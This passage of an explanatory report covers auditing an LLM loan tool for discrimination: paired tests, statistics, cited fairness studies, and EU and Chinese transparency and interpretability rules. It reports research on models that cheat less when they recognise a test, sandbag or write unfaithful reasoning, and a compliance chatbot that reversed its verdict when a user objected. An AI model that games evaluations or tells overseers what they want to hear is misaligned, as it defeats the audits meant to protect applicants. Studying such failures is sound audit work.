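Choosing the criterion is probably the hardest step, since reasonable criteria can conflict. For example, the tool might give a lot of weight to a long employment history in the country, which recent immigrants lack even if they repay reliably. It could then make the same decision on files that differ only in the applicant's name, and still wrongly refuse immigrants more often than other applicants. Lawyers would roughly call this indirect rather than direct discrimination, and an auditor who tests for only one can miss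 the other.

### A paired test of the loan tool

Suppose the auditor takes 1,000 real files and makes two versions of each. They differ only in details that suggest the applicant's origin, such as the name and place of birth. The tool assesses every version separately, with these results:

| | Foreign-origin version approved | Foreign-origin version refused |
|---|---|---|
| Local-origin version approved | 700 | 42 |
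| Local-origin version refused | 18 | 240 |

In 940 pairs both versions get the same recommendation, so these pairs don't show which group the tool favours. The evidence is in the other 60. If origin made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and the auditor would expect about 30 of each kind. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

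χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (42 − 18)² / 60 = 576 / 60 = 9.6

Here b and c are the two counts of pairs with different outcomes. With a neutral tool, a result at least this uneven would occur in about two audits out of 1,000 (p ≈ 0.002). *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) uses a slightly more cautious version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. That gives 8.8 and a p-value of about 0.003, so the conclusion is the same.

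The p-value indicates how strong the evidence is but not how large the fault is, so a report should also include the gap in refusal rates and its confidence interval. Here the tool refused 24 more foreign-origin versions than local-origin ones, a gap of 2.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.9 to 3.9 points.

Language models sometimes give different answers to the same file, so the two versions in a pair can also get different outcomes by chance. These chance differences favor each version equally often, so they don't raise the false-alarm rate, but they can hide a real effect. The auditor can reduce this noise by running each version several times.

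A test may find no significant difference because it used too few pairs. If the tool's true tendency were to split the 60 pairs 36 to 24, an audit of 1,000 pairs would detect it only about one time in three, and the auditor would need about 3,200 pairs to detect it four times out of five. A bank that wanted to pass could use only 100 pairs. The tool in the example would then give different outcomes in about six of them, perhaps four against one group and two against the other, which is far from significant. A finding of "no significant difference" therefore means little unless the report also gives the smallest gap that the test could reliably have found.

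The more tests an audit runs, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests on a fair tool, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. Careful auditors correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test.

### What a clean result can rule out

Some faults should never happen at all, such as a recommendation that quotes another customer's bank statement. Suppose the auditor checks 3,000 cases and finds no such fault. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the clean result, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

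(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n = 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

If a model has no failures in n test cases, the statistical rule of three puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A model that passes all 3,000 test cases could therefore still fail about 100 times a year if it handles 100,000 applications. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the auditor would need 30,000 cases without a failure.

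The limit applies only to cases like those in the sample. If all 3,000 files came from salaried employees, the result provides almost no evidence about self-employed applicants who send in handwritten accounts. The cases also have to be independent. If an auditor makes 3,000 files by putting different names on 12 old ones, the evidence is much weaker than the formula implies.

### Audits of models in lending and hiring

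The published audit closest to the bank's tool comes from the United States. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models two versions of each of 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had refused. The versions differed only in the neighbourhood's income relative to the surrounding metropolitan area and its share of residents from ethnic minorities. One version used the figures for the real neighbourhood, where many residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian. The other used the figures for a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income in the same metropolitan area.

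Three of the four models refused applications significantly more often with a minority neighbourhood than with a white one. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7 percent of applications with the real neighbourhood and 34.0 percent with a white neighbourhood in its place.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused both versions at almost the same rate, so an audit of its decisions alone would have largely cleared it. But its reasons differed between the two versions. Among the applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York that it refused in both versions, it gave "other" as a reason for 51.3 percent of the minority versions and 7.7 percent of the white ones. An applicant can't correct or contest a reason like that. A model tuned for finance cited credit history in about half of its refusals for Black neighbourhoods in Georgia, and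 more often for the minority versions, although the files contained no credit histories.

Instructing the models to be fair did not reliably reduce the gap. When Agarwal and colleagues told them to ignore the neighbourhood, Llama's average gap fell from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points, but another model, Qwen, saw its gap rise from 4.1 to 4.6. Telling Llama to act as a fair-lending examiner increased its gap to 14.1 points.

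These results probably overstate the risk for a real bank. The files lacked credit scores and savings, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood than they would have with a complete file. A bank would probably also license a much larger model. The prompt also gave the minority share as a number, which a bank can leave out. The experiment shows that these models use such a figure when given it, but it does not show that they would infer it from a postcode.

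In hiring, models often favour applicants with typically Black names. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real American jobs, with a typically white name on one and a typically Black name on the other. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

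Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names most, but it also had the largest gap against minority neighbourhoods in the mortgage study. The two studies used different signals, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, a bank would be unwise to rely on an audit that tested the same model on a different task.

More recent models may treat names more evenly. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction.

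They also tested whether their method could detect bias by planting artificial biases in the triage rankings. The method measured a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. Other auditors should run the same check, because otherwise a failure to detect bias could mean either that the model is fair or that the test isn't sensitive enough. Their own failure to detect bias is limited evidence of fairness, since each of the three fields had only 12 underlying files and the ranking tests for lending weren't sensitive enough to exclude a bias as large as one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid.

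Adding realistic detail to a test can also change the result. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports that models that had passed simple hiring tests became biased when the prompt included ordinary details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

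Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the signal of race or gender changed. Claude never mentioned race or gender in its written reasoning. An auditor who read only that reasoning would have missed the bias, which the paired test detected by comparing the decisions alone.

### Turning legal duties into automatic checks

Audits like these require specialists and time, so researchers have tried to write legal duties as software. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) translates the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems (Articles 8 to 15) and its marking duty (Article 50) into 43 checks. The software runs them before each release and while the system is in use. Each check passes or fails and leaves a record linked to the relevant article.

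This requires numbers that the Act doesn't contain. Article 15, for example, asks for an "appropriate" level of robustness. The framework makes the provider declare a threshold:

threshold = the higher of (a) the minimum for the field and (b) the level claimed in the documentation − the tolerated drop

Suppose the bank claims in its documentation that the loan tool resists 96 percent of attempts to manipulate it, the bank tolerates a drop of 2 points, and the suggested minimum in a published benchmark is 90 percent. The tool then has to reach 94 percent. An auditor can see and contest all three numbers, which is an improvement on a threshold that an expert has never written down. However, a provider can make the test easier by claiming less, until the threshold falls to the minimum, so a lot depends on who sets that minimum.

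Paul and Nandy tried the framework on two systems that companies were already using, an advisory chatbot in the same high-risk category as the loan tool and a generator of marketing texts. It found all eight problems that a manual audit had found in the chatbot and all four in the generator. The chatbot audit took 18 hours of work, compared with 72 for the manual audit, and people spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing what the software had flagged.

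The most useful finding concerned changes to the collection of documents that the chatbot searches, which the company hadn't thought worth auditing. The company rebuilt the collection three times in six weeks. The model didn't change, but the chatbot's rate of false statements on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2 to 7.1 percent. The software detected the first rebuild by comparing hashes of the collection, while the company's manual audits took place only once a quarter.

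Two systems are a small sample, and finding 12 known problems doesn't show how often the software raises false alarms. The checks also reflect one reading of the Act, which a regulator might not share. The fairness check passes if none of eight features of the text, such as its tone or how cautious it is, differs significantly between groups of users, so a provider could make the check easier to pass by using fewer test questions.

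Free online compliance checkers, advertised as giving an answer within minutes, can't support the same conclusions as testing the model. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 checkers and analysed 48 reports that eight of them produced for six invented cases. Ten of the 12 covered the rules on prohibited practices and on which systems are high-risk. Only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, on matters such as data, records and accuracy. The European Commission's own checker covered none of these articles.

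The checkers mostly sort systems into categories and should not be expected to do a full audit, but a company could mistake the result for one. None of the 12 checked whether the user's answers were complete or consistent. On average, 65 percent of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". One chatbot classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk after the user objected. The second answer may have been right, but a checker that changes its answer because a user objects is useless as evidence.

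Another approach tests models' knowledge of the law. In *EADC*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with legal experts to turn EU and Chinese rules, including the Interim Measures, into more than 4,400 questions, which they put to 24 models. Including the required points counts for 60 percent of the score and avoiding prohibited content counts for 40 percent, so an empty answer would score 40 percent. More importantly, the benchmark measures whether a model recognises a legal problem when asked about it, and a model that explains discrimination law perfectly could still unlawfully discriminate when recommending which applicants to refuse.

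### Why a tool can pass and still be unfair

A pass applies only to the version of the tool that was tested, with the same instructions and documents. Replacing the model can reverse which group is disadvantaged. In tests by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's models favoured white names in 2023 and Black names in 2024, and a 2026 model showed no measurable gap. A bank that audited its tool with the 2023 model and then upgraded to the 2024 one would have had a report describing a bias that no longer existed, and the new bias would have gone unreported.

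Companies can also choose which test results to publish. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models assess male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with the same qualifications. Every model's average salary estimate was about 1 to 3 percent higher for the male versions. But when the same models recommended jobs, they favoured management only slightly more for men. An employer could publish only the job recommendation results without saying anything untrue. However, the versions also differed in wording, such as describing men as "decisive" and women as "empathetic", and this accounted for a good part of the salary gap.

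A bank can also get a flattering result by repeating a test. If a tool would fail a fair test four times out of five, a bank that runs five independent tests and reports only the best has a 67 percent chance of reporting a pass. The bank can be just as selective in the explanations it gives an auditor, by picking cases in which the reasons the tool gives match its behaviour.

Even honest auditors can make mistakes. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions and at first seemed to find a bias against Black applicants. The effect almost disappeared when they compared ratings of the same applications, because the two groups had received different files. They also found that a candidate gained about 0.11 places from being first on the list, which was at least comparable to any effect of ethnicity or gender they measured.

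### Models that recognise a test

The tool may also behave differently because the model recognises the audit. Anthropic looked for signs of this in its audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that evidence from inside the model linked recognition of a test to a specific choice in 43 percent of the audit's transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

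A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts a model to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a few days and used one rather artificial task, and the author calls it very tentative.

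In the OpenAI study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), all six models did worse in safety tests than in similar situations from real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a wrong description shifted the results in the opposite direction from a correct one. So a model that recognizes a test doesn't always do better on it. The effect seems to depend on whether the model guesses the test's purpose correctly.

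The auditor should therefore hide the purpose of the loan audit. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four different names side by side, the models always ranked the candidates equally. When they then asked what the request had been for, without suggesting an answer, 89 percent of the answers mentioned a test of fairness or bias. Only 2 percent did when the applications also differed in quality.

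A loan tool is easier to test covertly than a general assistant because every request has the same format. If the auditor sends the two versions of a file on different days, among ordinary applications and through the bank's own software, little distinguishes them from real applications. A clumsy edit, such as changing the name on the form but not on a payslip, could still reveal the test.

### How far real use and repeated audits help

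An auditor can reduce many of these problems by sampling the tool's real recommendations and repeating the audit regularly. Real applications aren't tests, so the model has no test to detect. If the auditor draws the sample from complete logs, the bank can't select the flattering cases. OpenAI already combines fixed tests with monitoring of real use, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes what each method can reveal and its limits.

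Data from real use, however, includes no second version of an applicant with a different name, so an auditor can use it to find a difference between groups but not to determine the cause. To make that comparison, the auditor can copy real files, edit them and run a paired test on the copies, but this brings back some of the risk that the model will recognize the test.

The bank also never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can count the loans that went wrong, but to count mistaken refusals directly it would have to lend to some applicants it would normally turn down, which few banks will do for an audit.

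Repeating the audit helps most with fairly common faults. A fault that affects 1 percent of files will almost certainly appear in a monthly sample of 500. A fault that affects one file in 10,000 has only a 45 percent chance of appearing in a year of such samples, and a reviewer would still have to notice it.

Faults can also go undetected between audits. If the bank handles 100,000 applications a year and audits the tool every quarter, a fault that starts just after an audit can affect 25,000 applications before the next one. The bank can find faults sooner by retesting whenever it changes the model, the instructions or the lending policy, as Governance-as-Code does with its document checks. But the developer may change a hosted model without telling the bank, so scheduled audits are still necessary.

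None of this stops a company from choosing weak tests. One remedy is to let outsiders examine the tests as well as the results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which the research organisation's staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing how well the company's internal evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Six weeks is short, and OpenAI had to agree to the terms. A bank's supervisor wouldn't need the bank's agreement to examine its tests of the loan tool, but it would need staff who can tell whether a test was large enough to detect a problem.

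## Where the rules ask for interpretability evidence

No binding provision of the AI Act or the Interim Measures requires a company to produce evidence of what happened inside a model. A paired test can't supply this evidence, though it can show that an applicant's name changed a recommendation. Some provisions accept evidence from inside the model alongside other evidence, while others only require that certain people can understand the output.

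Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour with evidence from inside the model. They look for features, such as a pattern of activity that appears whenever the model infers someone's nationality, and circuits, which are groups of components that work together. The AI Act uses "interpret" in the more ordinary sense of knowing what an output means and how far to trust it, so the word does not imply a requirement for evidence from inside the model.

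### Article 13: what the bank must tell its loan officers

According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. This is a weaker requirement than enabling them to understand the model. The type and degree of transparency need only be "appropriate" for the provider and deployer to meet their other duties.

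The bank is both provider and deployer of its loan tool, so in practice this information passes from its software team to its loan officers. The developer of the underlying model is not the tool's provider and has no duties under Article 13.

The provider must supply instructions for use, and three of the items they must contain concern explanation:

- **Point (b)(iv):** "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output.
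- **Point (b)(vii):** "where applicable", information that helps deployers interpret the output.
- **Point (d):** the human oversight measures, including technical measures that make outputs easier to interpret.

The words "where applicable" weaken the first two items considerably. If a tool has explanatory features, the provider has to describe them, but point (b)(iv) doesn't clearly require anyone to build them. Point (d) has no such qualification, but a confidence score or a link to the relevant line of a payslip could satisfy it.

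The instructions must also be "correct". The bank could easily breach this requirement if it told its officers, without testing the claim, that the tool's written reasons show how the model decided.

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, reads the article more strictly. In a non-binding guide (AESIA, 2025), it interprets point (b)(iv) as allowing deployers to "understand and evaluate the internal logic of the model". Its practical advice is to choose the simplest model that does the job, even though this interpretation sounds like a demand for interpretability evidence. For a system that grants aid to poor families, AESIA recommends decision trees and linear regressions. It rules out neural networks because the loss of transparency would matter there and a small gain in accuracy might not.

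AESIA suggests that providers still using an opaque model probe it with inputs, record the outputs and build a simpler model that imitates it. Despite its strict reading, AESIA therefore accepts evidence from outside the model, though it acknowledges that this doesn't make the original fully transparent. Its example, ProfWeight, also uses data from a network's intermediate layers, which the guide doesn't mention.

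The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems don't settle how much transparency is enough, because they cover only whether a system is high-risk. As datalawgy points out in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, they do not address compliance with the requirements themselves.

### Article 14: tools for the person in charge

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to "correctly interpret" its output, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available" (European Commission, *Article 14*).

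This phrase is the most useful one in the Act for anyone who wants regulators to use interpretability research, but it refers to tools that already exist and mentions them only as an example. Methods that analyse a model's internal activity could become "available" if companies start to sell them as ordinary products. Until then, a bank that reaches its model only through a programming interface can reply that it has no access to that activity.

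The neighbouring points require overseers to be aware that they may rely too much on the system, and to be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it. A loan officer can do all of this without knowing anything about the model's internals. Articles 13 and 14 will both apply to the loan tool from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's pages on each article.

An early attempt to turn the two articles into a test shows that they correspond only loosely to analysis of a model's internals. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), which translates the Act into benchmarks for language models, reads the articles as an interpretability requirement and notes that mechanistic interpretability shows some early promise. However, its benchmarks measure other properties, including how well a model can judge whether its own answers are correct. This is useful to an officer, but a model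 could pass these benchmarks and still refuse applicants because of their postcode.

### The safety chapter of the general-purpose AI code

The rules provide a firmer basis for using internal evidence when developers' models pose systemic risk. Article 55 of the Act requires these developers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, and the safety chapter of the general-purpose AI code offers a voluntary way to comply. According to a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs assumed when drafting the chapter that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

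The chapter never uses the word "interpretability". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". Its examples include question sets, benchmarks, adversarial testing, simulations, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task. None of the examples is an analysis of internal computation, although the list is open-ended.

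Other passages come closer:

| Passage | What it provides | Internal evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 3.4 | Evaluators get access to activations, gradients and logits, "as appropriate" | Accepted, and sometimes necessary |
| Glossary, "internal validity" | Evaluators can support their results with reasoning traces that represent the model's "inner workings" | Accepted |
| Appendix 1.3.3 | Developers consider a lack of appropriate explainability as a possible source of systemic risk | Not specified |
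| Measure 7.5 | Developers report important changes, for example that a model's visible reasoning has become harder to read | Not required |
| Measure 9.2 | After a serious incident, developers analyse its root cause | Accepted |

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally for a particular input. Gradients measure how much a result would change if one of those numbers, or a weight, changed slightly. Logits are the raw scores from which the model derives the probability of each possible next token. Most kinds of internal analysis require more than the finished text, so Appendix 3.4 is the chapter's most important passage for interpretability.

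The glossary limits the qualifier "as appropriate" by defining "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A developer would therefore find it hard to justify withholding activations from an evaluation that couldn't work without them. Independent external evaluators must get adequate access on the same terms, but nobody with access to activations is obliged to analyse them.

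The chapter focuses more on the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Developers can monitor this reasoning even when they hide it from users, and Samwald and colleagues count filtering out training data that could lead to "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces" as a safety measure. The glossary's example covers only traces that are representative of the model's inner workings, which implies that visible reasoning can be unfaithful. An evaluator could test whether the reasoning is faithful by editing it and checking whether the answer changes accordingly, or by comparing it with evidence from the model's internals.

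The root-cause analysis has to cover the outputs that led to an incident and "the factors that contributed to their generation". Those factors could be internal to the model, but the chapter's examples are the inputs and any safeguards that failed. A developer can get both from its logs. The analysis doesn't have to be in the first report, and the final report is due within 60 days after the developer resolves the incident.

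These duties could grow without any change to the text, because the Future of Life Institute page defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", which goes beyond best practice. Signatories must also use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by deliberately underperforming. Anthropic already uses evidence from inside its models to look for signs that they recognise a test. If such analysis proved clearly better than behavioural tests at finding deception, a signatory would struggle to justify ignoring it. Interpretability evidence seems most likely to become an obligation in practice this way, though only for the most capable models, and for systemic risks rather than loan refusals.

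### European and international standards

A European standard could specify in more detail what Articles 13 and 14 require, but the drafts are unfinished. In December 2025, AESIA referred to a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. CEN and CENELEC have since separated these subjects.

CEN-CENELEC's draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, came out on 7 August 2026 and was open for public comment until 7 October. Its clause on interpreting outputs takes up about one of its 29 pages. According to the contents list, the clause covers support and training material for the people assigned to oversee the system. A separate clause covers testing for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Judging by these headings, the draft probably deals more with screen design and staff training than with the model's internals.

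Catalogue entries for CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18229-2 are inconsistent. One European catalogue lists it as a standard with requirements and guidance on transparency for organisations in any sector, but the German catalogue still lists the CEN-CENELEC project with that number as "Accuracy and robustness". Neither entry shows that the standard is finished.

The Commission has already cited the quality management standard in the Official Journal, and the standard has been in force since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It doesn't specify how a bank should explain an output.

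iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) describes a transparency taxonomy, a neutral set of terms for what an organisation discloses about an AI system. ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, a voluntary technical specification, describes approaches to explainability and interpretability for people with different needs, such as developers, users and regulators. A company could use internal analysis as one of its approaches, but the specification doesn't make that a condition of selling a system in the EU.

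### The Chinese wording

The transparency clause of the Interim Measures, Article 4(5), is too vague to support a specific demand for internal evidence.

Article 19 is more promising because providers under inspection must explain their "algorithm mechanisms". The Chinese phrase, 算法机制机理, combines two words for mechanism. Scientists use the second, 机理, for an underlying process, such as how a drug acts on the body. On its own, the phrase could cover the computation inside a language model.

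Its history suggests a more modest meaning. The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms already required providers to regularly review their algorithm mechanisms, models, data and results. For a video feed, the mechanism could be a set of ranking rules, such as how much weight a video gets when people watch it to the end. An inspector probably expects a similar account of a chatbot, covering its training, filters and sources of information. But Article 19 also lets inspectors demand "necessary" technical support, which could include internal evidence.

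The 2021 rules also encourage, but don't require, providers to make the rules they use to search, rank and recommend content more transparent and explainable.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework comes closest to requiring an explanation of how a model works internally. The standards committee TC260 published the first version in September 2024, and versions 2.0 and 3.0 followed in September 2025 and September 2026. The first version treats poor explainability as a risk because people may be unable to predict an opaque model's outputs or trace the cause of a fault. It recommends clear explanations of a system's internal structure, reasoning logic and results, and these explanations should accurately reflect how the system produced its results.

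That wording is stronger than anything in Article 13, but the framework is guidance and creates no legal duties. It also sets no test for whether an explanation is accurate. A developer could describe a model's layers and training in detail and still not know why it rejected a particular applicant.

The People's Bank of China's standard for evaluating AI algorithms in finance, JR/T 0221-2021, is more relevant to the loan tool. It covers security, accuracy, performance and explainability, with explainability evaluated from a model's preparation through to its use. Like the GB/T standards, it is only a recommendation, but it applies whether or not a tool serves the public, unlike the Interim Measures. It was issued in 2021, before large language models spread in banking, and is easier to apply to a credit score with 20 known inputs than to a model that reads a whole loan file.

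### The argument that the law requires mechanistic interpretability

Someone who wants regulators to demand internal analysis could argue as follows:

1. The law requires that people can understand a model's outputs.
2. People can't understand an output unless they know what really caused it.
3. Only analysis of the model's internal computation can reveal the real causes.

If all this is true, a bank can't lawfully use its loan tool without mechanistic evidence. Each step of the argument has some support in the legal texts or in research.

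#### Does the law require understandable outputs?

The EU rules broadly require interpretability evidence for high-risk systems. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) goes a little further and says the AI Act "mandates explainability" for such systems. This summary is defensible, but it leaves out the qualifications in Article 13, which requires outputs that deployers can interpret and, where applicable, information relevant to explaining them.

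*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) interprets Article 13 as governing transparency from provider to deployer, and notes that instructions for use are a familiar tool of EU product safety law. The comparison suggests a fairly modest duty, since a machine's instructions have to make it safe to operate without having to teach the operator engineering. The applicant's own rights come from other provisions, such as Article 86.

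The rules also leave open the level of understanding required. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) favors internal analysis, but it describes such rules as setting outcomes for transparency while leaving the method to companies. It adds that guidance on the AI Act acknowledges the required level of transparency is unclear in the regulation. China's binding texts support this step of the argument even less, because Article 19 concerns what inspectors learn and Article 4(5) doesn't mention understanding an output.

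#### Does understanding an output require knowing its causes?

A doctor can interpret a thermometer reading without knowing how the sensor works, as long as the doctor knows how accurate it is and when it fails. Suppose the bank's tests show that experienced reviewers overturn 8 of every 100 refusals the tool recommends, but 20 of every 100 when the applicant is self-employed. An officer who knows these figures can interpret a refusal much better, although the figures don't show why the tool recommended it.

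Recital 72 of the EU AI Act offers the best support for a duty to provide interpretability evidence, but it doesn't create one, because a recital can't add a duty that the articles don't contain. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's text, deployers should be able to "understand how the AI system works", which is more than interpreting its output. But the information the recital lists, such as the system's limitations and known risks, doesn't require internal analysis.

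The causes of a decision matter more when the tool gives reasons for it. An officer who believes that debts led to a refusal, when the postcode did, hasn't "correctly" interpreted the tool's output. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly under the GDPR when it required companies to explain the procedure they "actually applied". The law therefore supports a narrower claim than the argument needs, which is that any reason a company gives for a decision must be true, without requiring the company to discover every cause.

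*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) supports this narrower claim. It links provisions of the Act, including Articles 11, 13 and 14, to desired properties of explanation methods, then scores methods against them. Methods strong on faithfulness and robustness (small changes to the input don't disrupt the explanation) repeatedly scored near the top. The scores depend on the researchers' judgement of how strongly each provision requires each property. Varying those judgements by up to 20 percent didn't change the faithfulness and robustness scores for Article 11 and Annex IV, but this can't show that a court would accept the links between provisions and properties.

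#### Can only internal analysis reveal the causes?

This is the weakest step, because a paired test can identify a cause without anyone opening the model.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* ranks only "model-agnostic" methods, which work from a model's inputs and outputs alone. They include counterfactuals and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. The paper warns that a high score doesn't guarantee compliance and that people can set these methods up badly, but it still ranks them as serious candidates for meeting the Act's requirements.

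US lending rules have been more specific about explanations than Article 13. In 2023, according to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, rejected generic reasons for refusing credit. A lender that refused someone credit because of their spending habits had to identify which behaviour led to the refusal. In 2025, the bureau's examiners were using open-source tools to look for less discriminatory models, and checked models with more than 1,000 variables for proxies for protected characteristics. A lender could do much of this by testing and comparing models without examining their internals.

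Defenders of internal analysis are right that outside tests have gaps. An auditor who doesn't think to change the postcode won't discover that it affects the decision, and a test may miss a rare trigger or let the model detect that it is being tested. Internal evidence could suggest what to test next, or show that a model had inferred a trait that wasn't in the file. It is a valuable addition to outside tests, but it isn't the only way to identify causes and may have gaps of its own. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* acknowledges that the field still largely can't credibly claim that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, even when the model's weights are public.

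For AI agents, records of their actions may matter more than either kind of analysis. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues that compliance is more likely to depend on reconstructing an agent's inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes than on presenting its written reasoning as an explanation. If the loan tool received the wrong debt figure from a credit agency, the record of that query explains the error better than a map of the model's circuits would.

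#### What follows if the argument fails

Even if every step of the argument were sound, its conclusion would be too broad. If only internal analysis could satisfy the law, and nobody could yet explain a whole recommendation that way, banks would have to stop using language models for credit scoring. AESIA's guide allows for this outcome, saying that a provider may have to discard an opaque model. But the Act lists uses such as credit scoring as high-risk so that companies can continue them under conditions, and "an appropriate type and degree" of transparency would be odd wording for a ban.

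A more modest case for interpretability evidence fits the rules better. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that understanding a model's internals could help developers meet their duty to evaluate it, and might one day help authorities verify compliance. It also finds that current governance efforts rarely specify how to use this understanding. Developers and supervisors can therefore use interpretability evidence wherever it is better than the alternatives, but a bank doesn't break the law merely by lacking it.

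The table sorts the main texts by what they ask for. "Accepted" means internal evidence can help meet the provision, but other evidence may be enough.

| Provision | Internal evidence | What it asks for | Recipient | Force and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Not required | Outputs that can be interpreted; instructions for use | Deployer | Binding from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
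| AI Act, Article 14 | Accepted | Means to interpret, override and stop the system | People who oversee it | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Not required | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Affected person | Binding, formally since 2 August 2026, but its practical start is disputed |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Accepted | Access to evaluate a general-purpose model | AI Office and its experts | Binding; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
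| Code, safety chapter | Accepted | State-of-the-art evaluations, with access to internals where appropriate | Evaluators; AI Office gets the results | Voluntary; July 2025 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Not settled | Support and training for interpreting outputs | People who oversee the system | Draft; comments closed 7 October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Accepted | A choice of approaches to explainability | Depends on the audience | Voluntary; 2025 |
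| Interim Measures, Article 4(5) | Not required | "Effective measures to increase transparency" | Not specified | Binding since 15 August 2023 |
| Interim Measures, Article 19 | Accepted | An account of training data and algorithm mechanisms | Inspectors | Binding since 15 August 2023 |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Recommended, without a test | An accurate account of structure, reasoning and results | Not specified | Guidance; first version September 2024, version 3.0 September 2026 |
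| JR/T 0221-2021 | Accepted | An evaluation of explainability, from preparation to use | Financial institutions and assessors | Recommended standard; 2021 |

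## What interpretability methods can show an auditor

Several EU and Chinese provisions allow evidence from inside a model, but none sets a standard for its quality. A supervisor that receives such evidence about the bank's loan tool must decide for itself what the evidence proves.

An auditor might receive four kinds of evidence. The first is the model's written reasoning, which people often treat as a record of what happened inside the model, although it isn't strictly internal evidence.

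| Evidence | Claim it can support | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | "The model wrote that debts were the reason" | The text the model generates before its answer |
| Probe | "The applicant's origin can be read from the model's activations" | Activations, and files from applicants of known origin |
| Breakdown into features | "These parts of the computation contributed to the recommendation" | Activations and weights, and analysis tools trained for that model |
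| Intervention | "Removing the origin signal changes the recommendation" | The ability to alter activations while the model runs |

A bank that accesses its model through an API usually gets only text. It needs the developer's help or a model with downloadable weights to get the other three kinds.

### Written reasoning and the hint test

Researchers had doubts about written reasoning well before 2025. In 2023, for instance, an Anthropic team cut short or corrupted Claude models' reasoning and found that the effect on the answer varied a lot by task.

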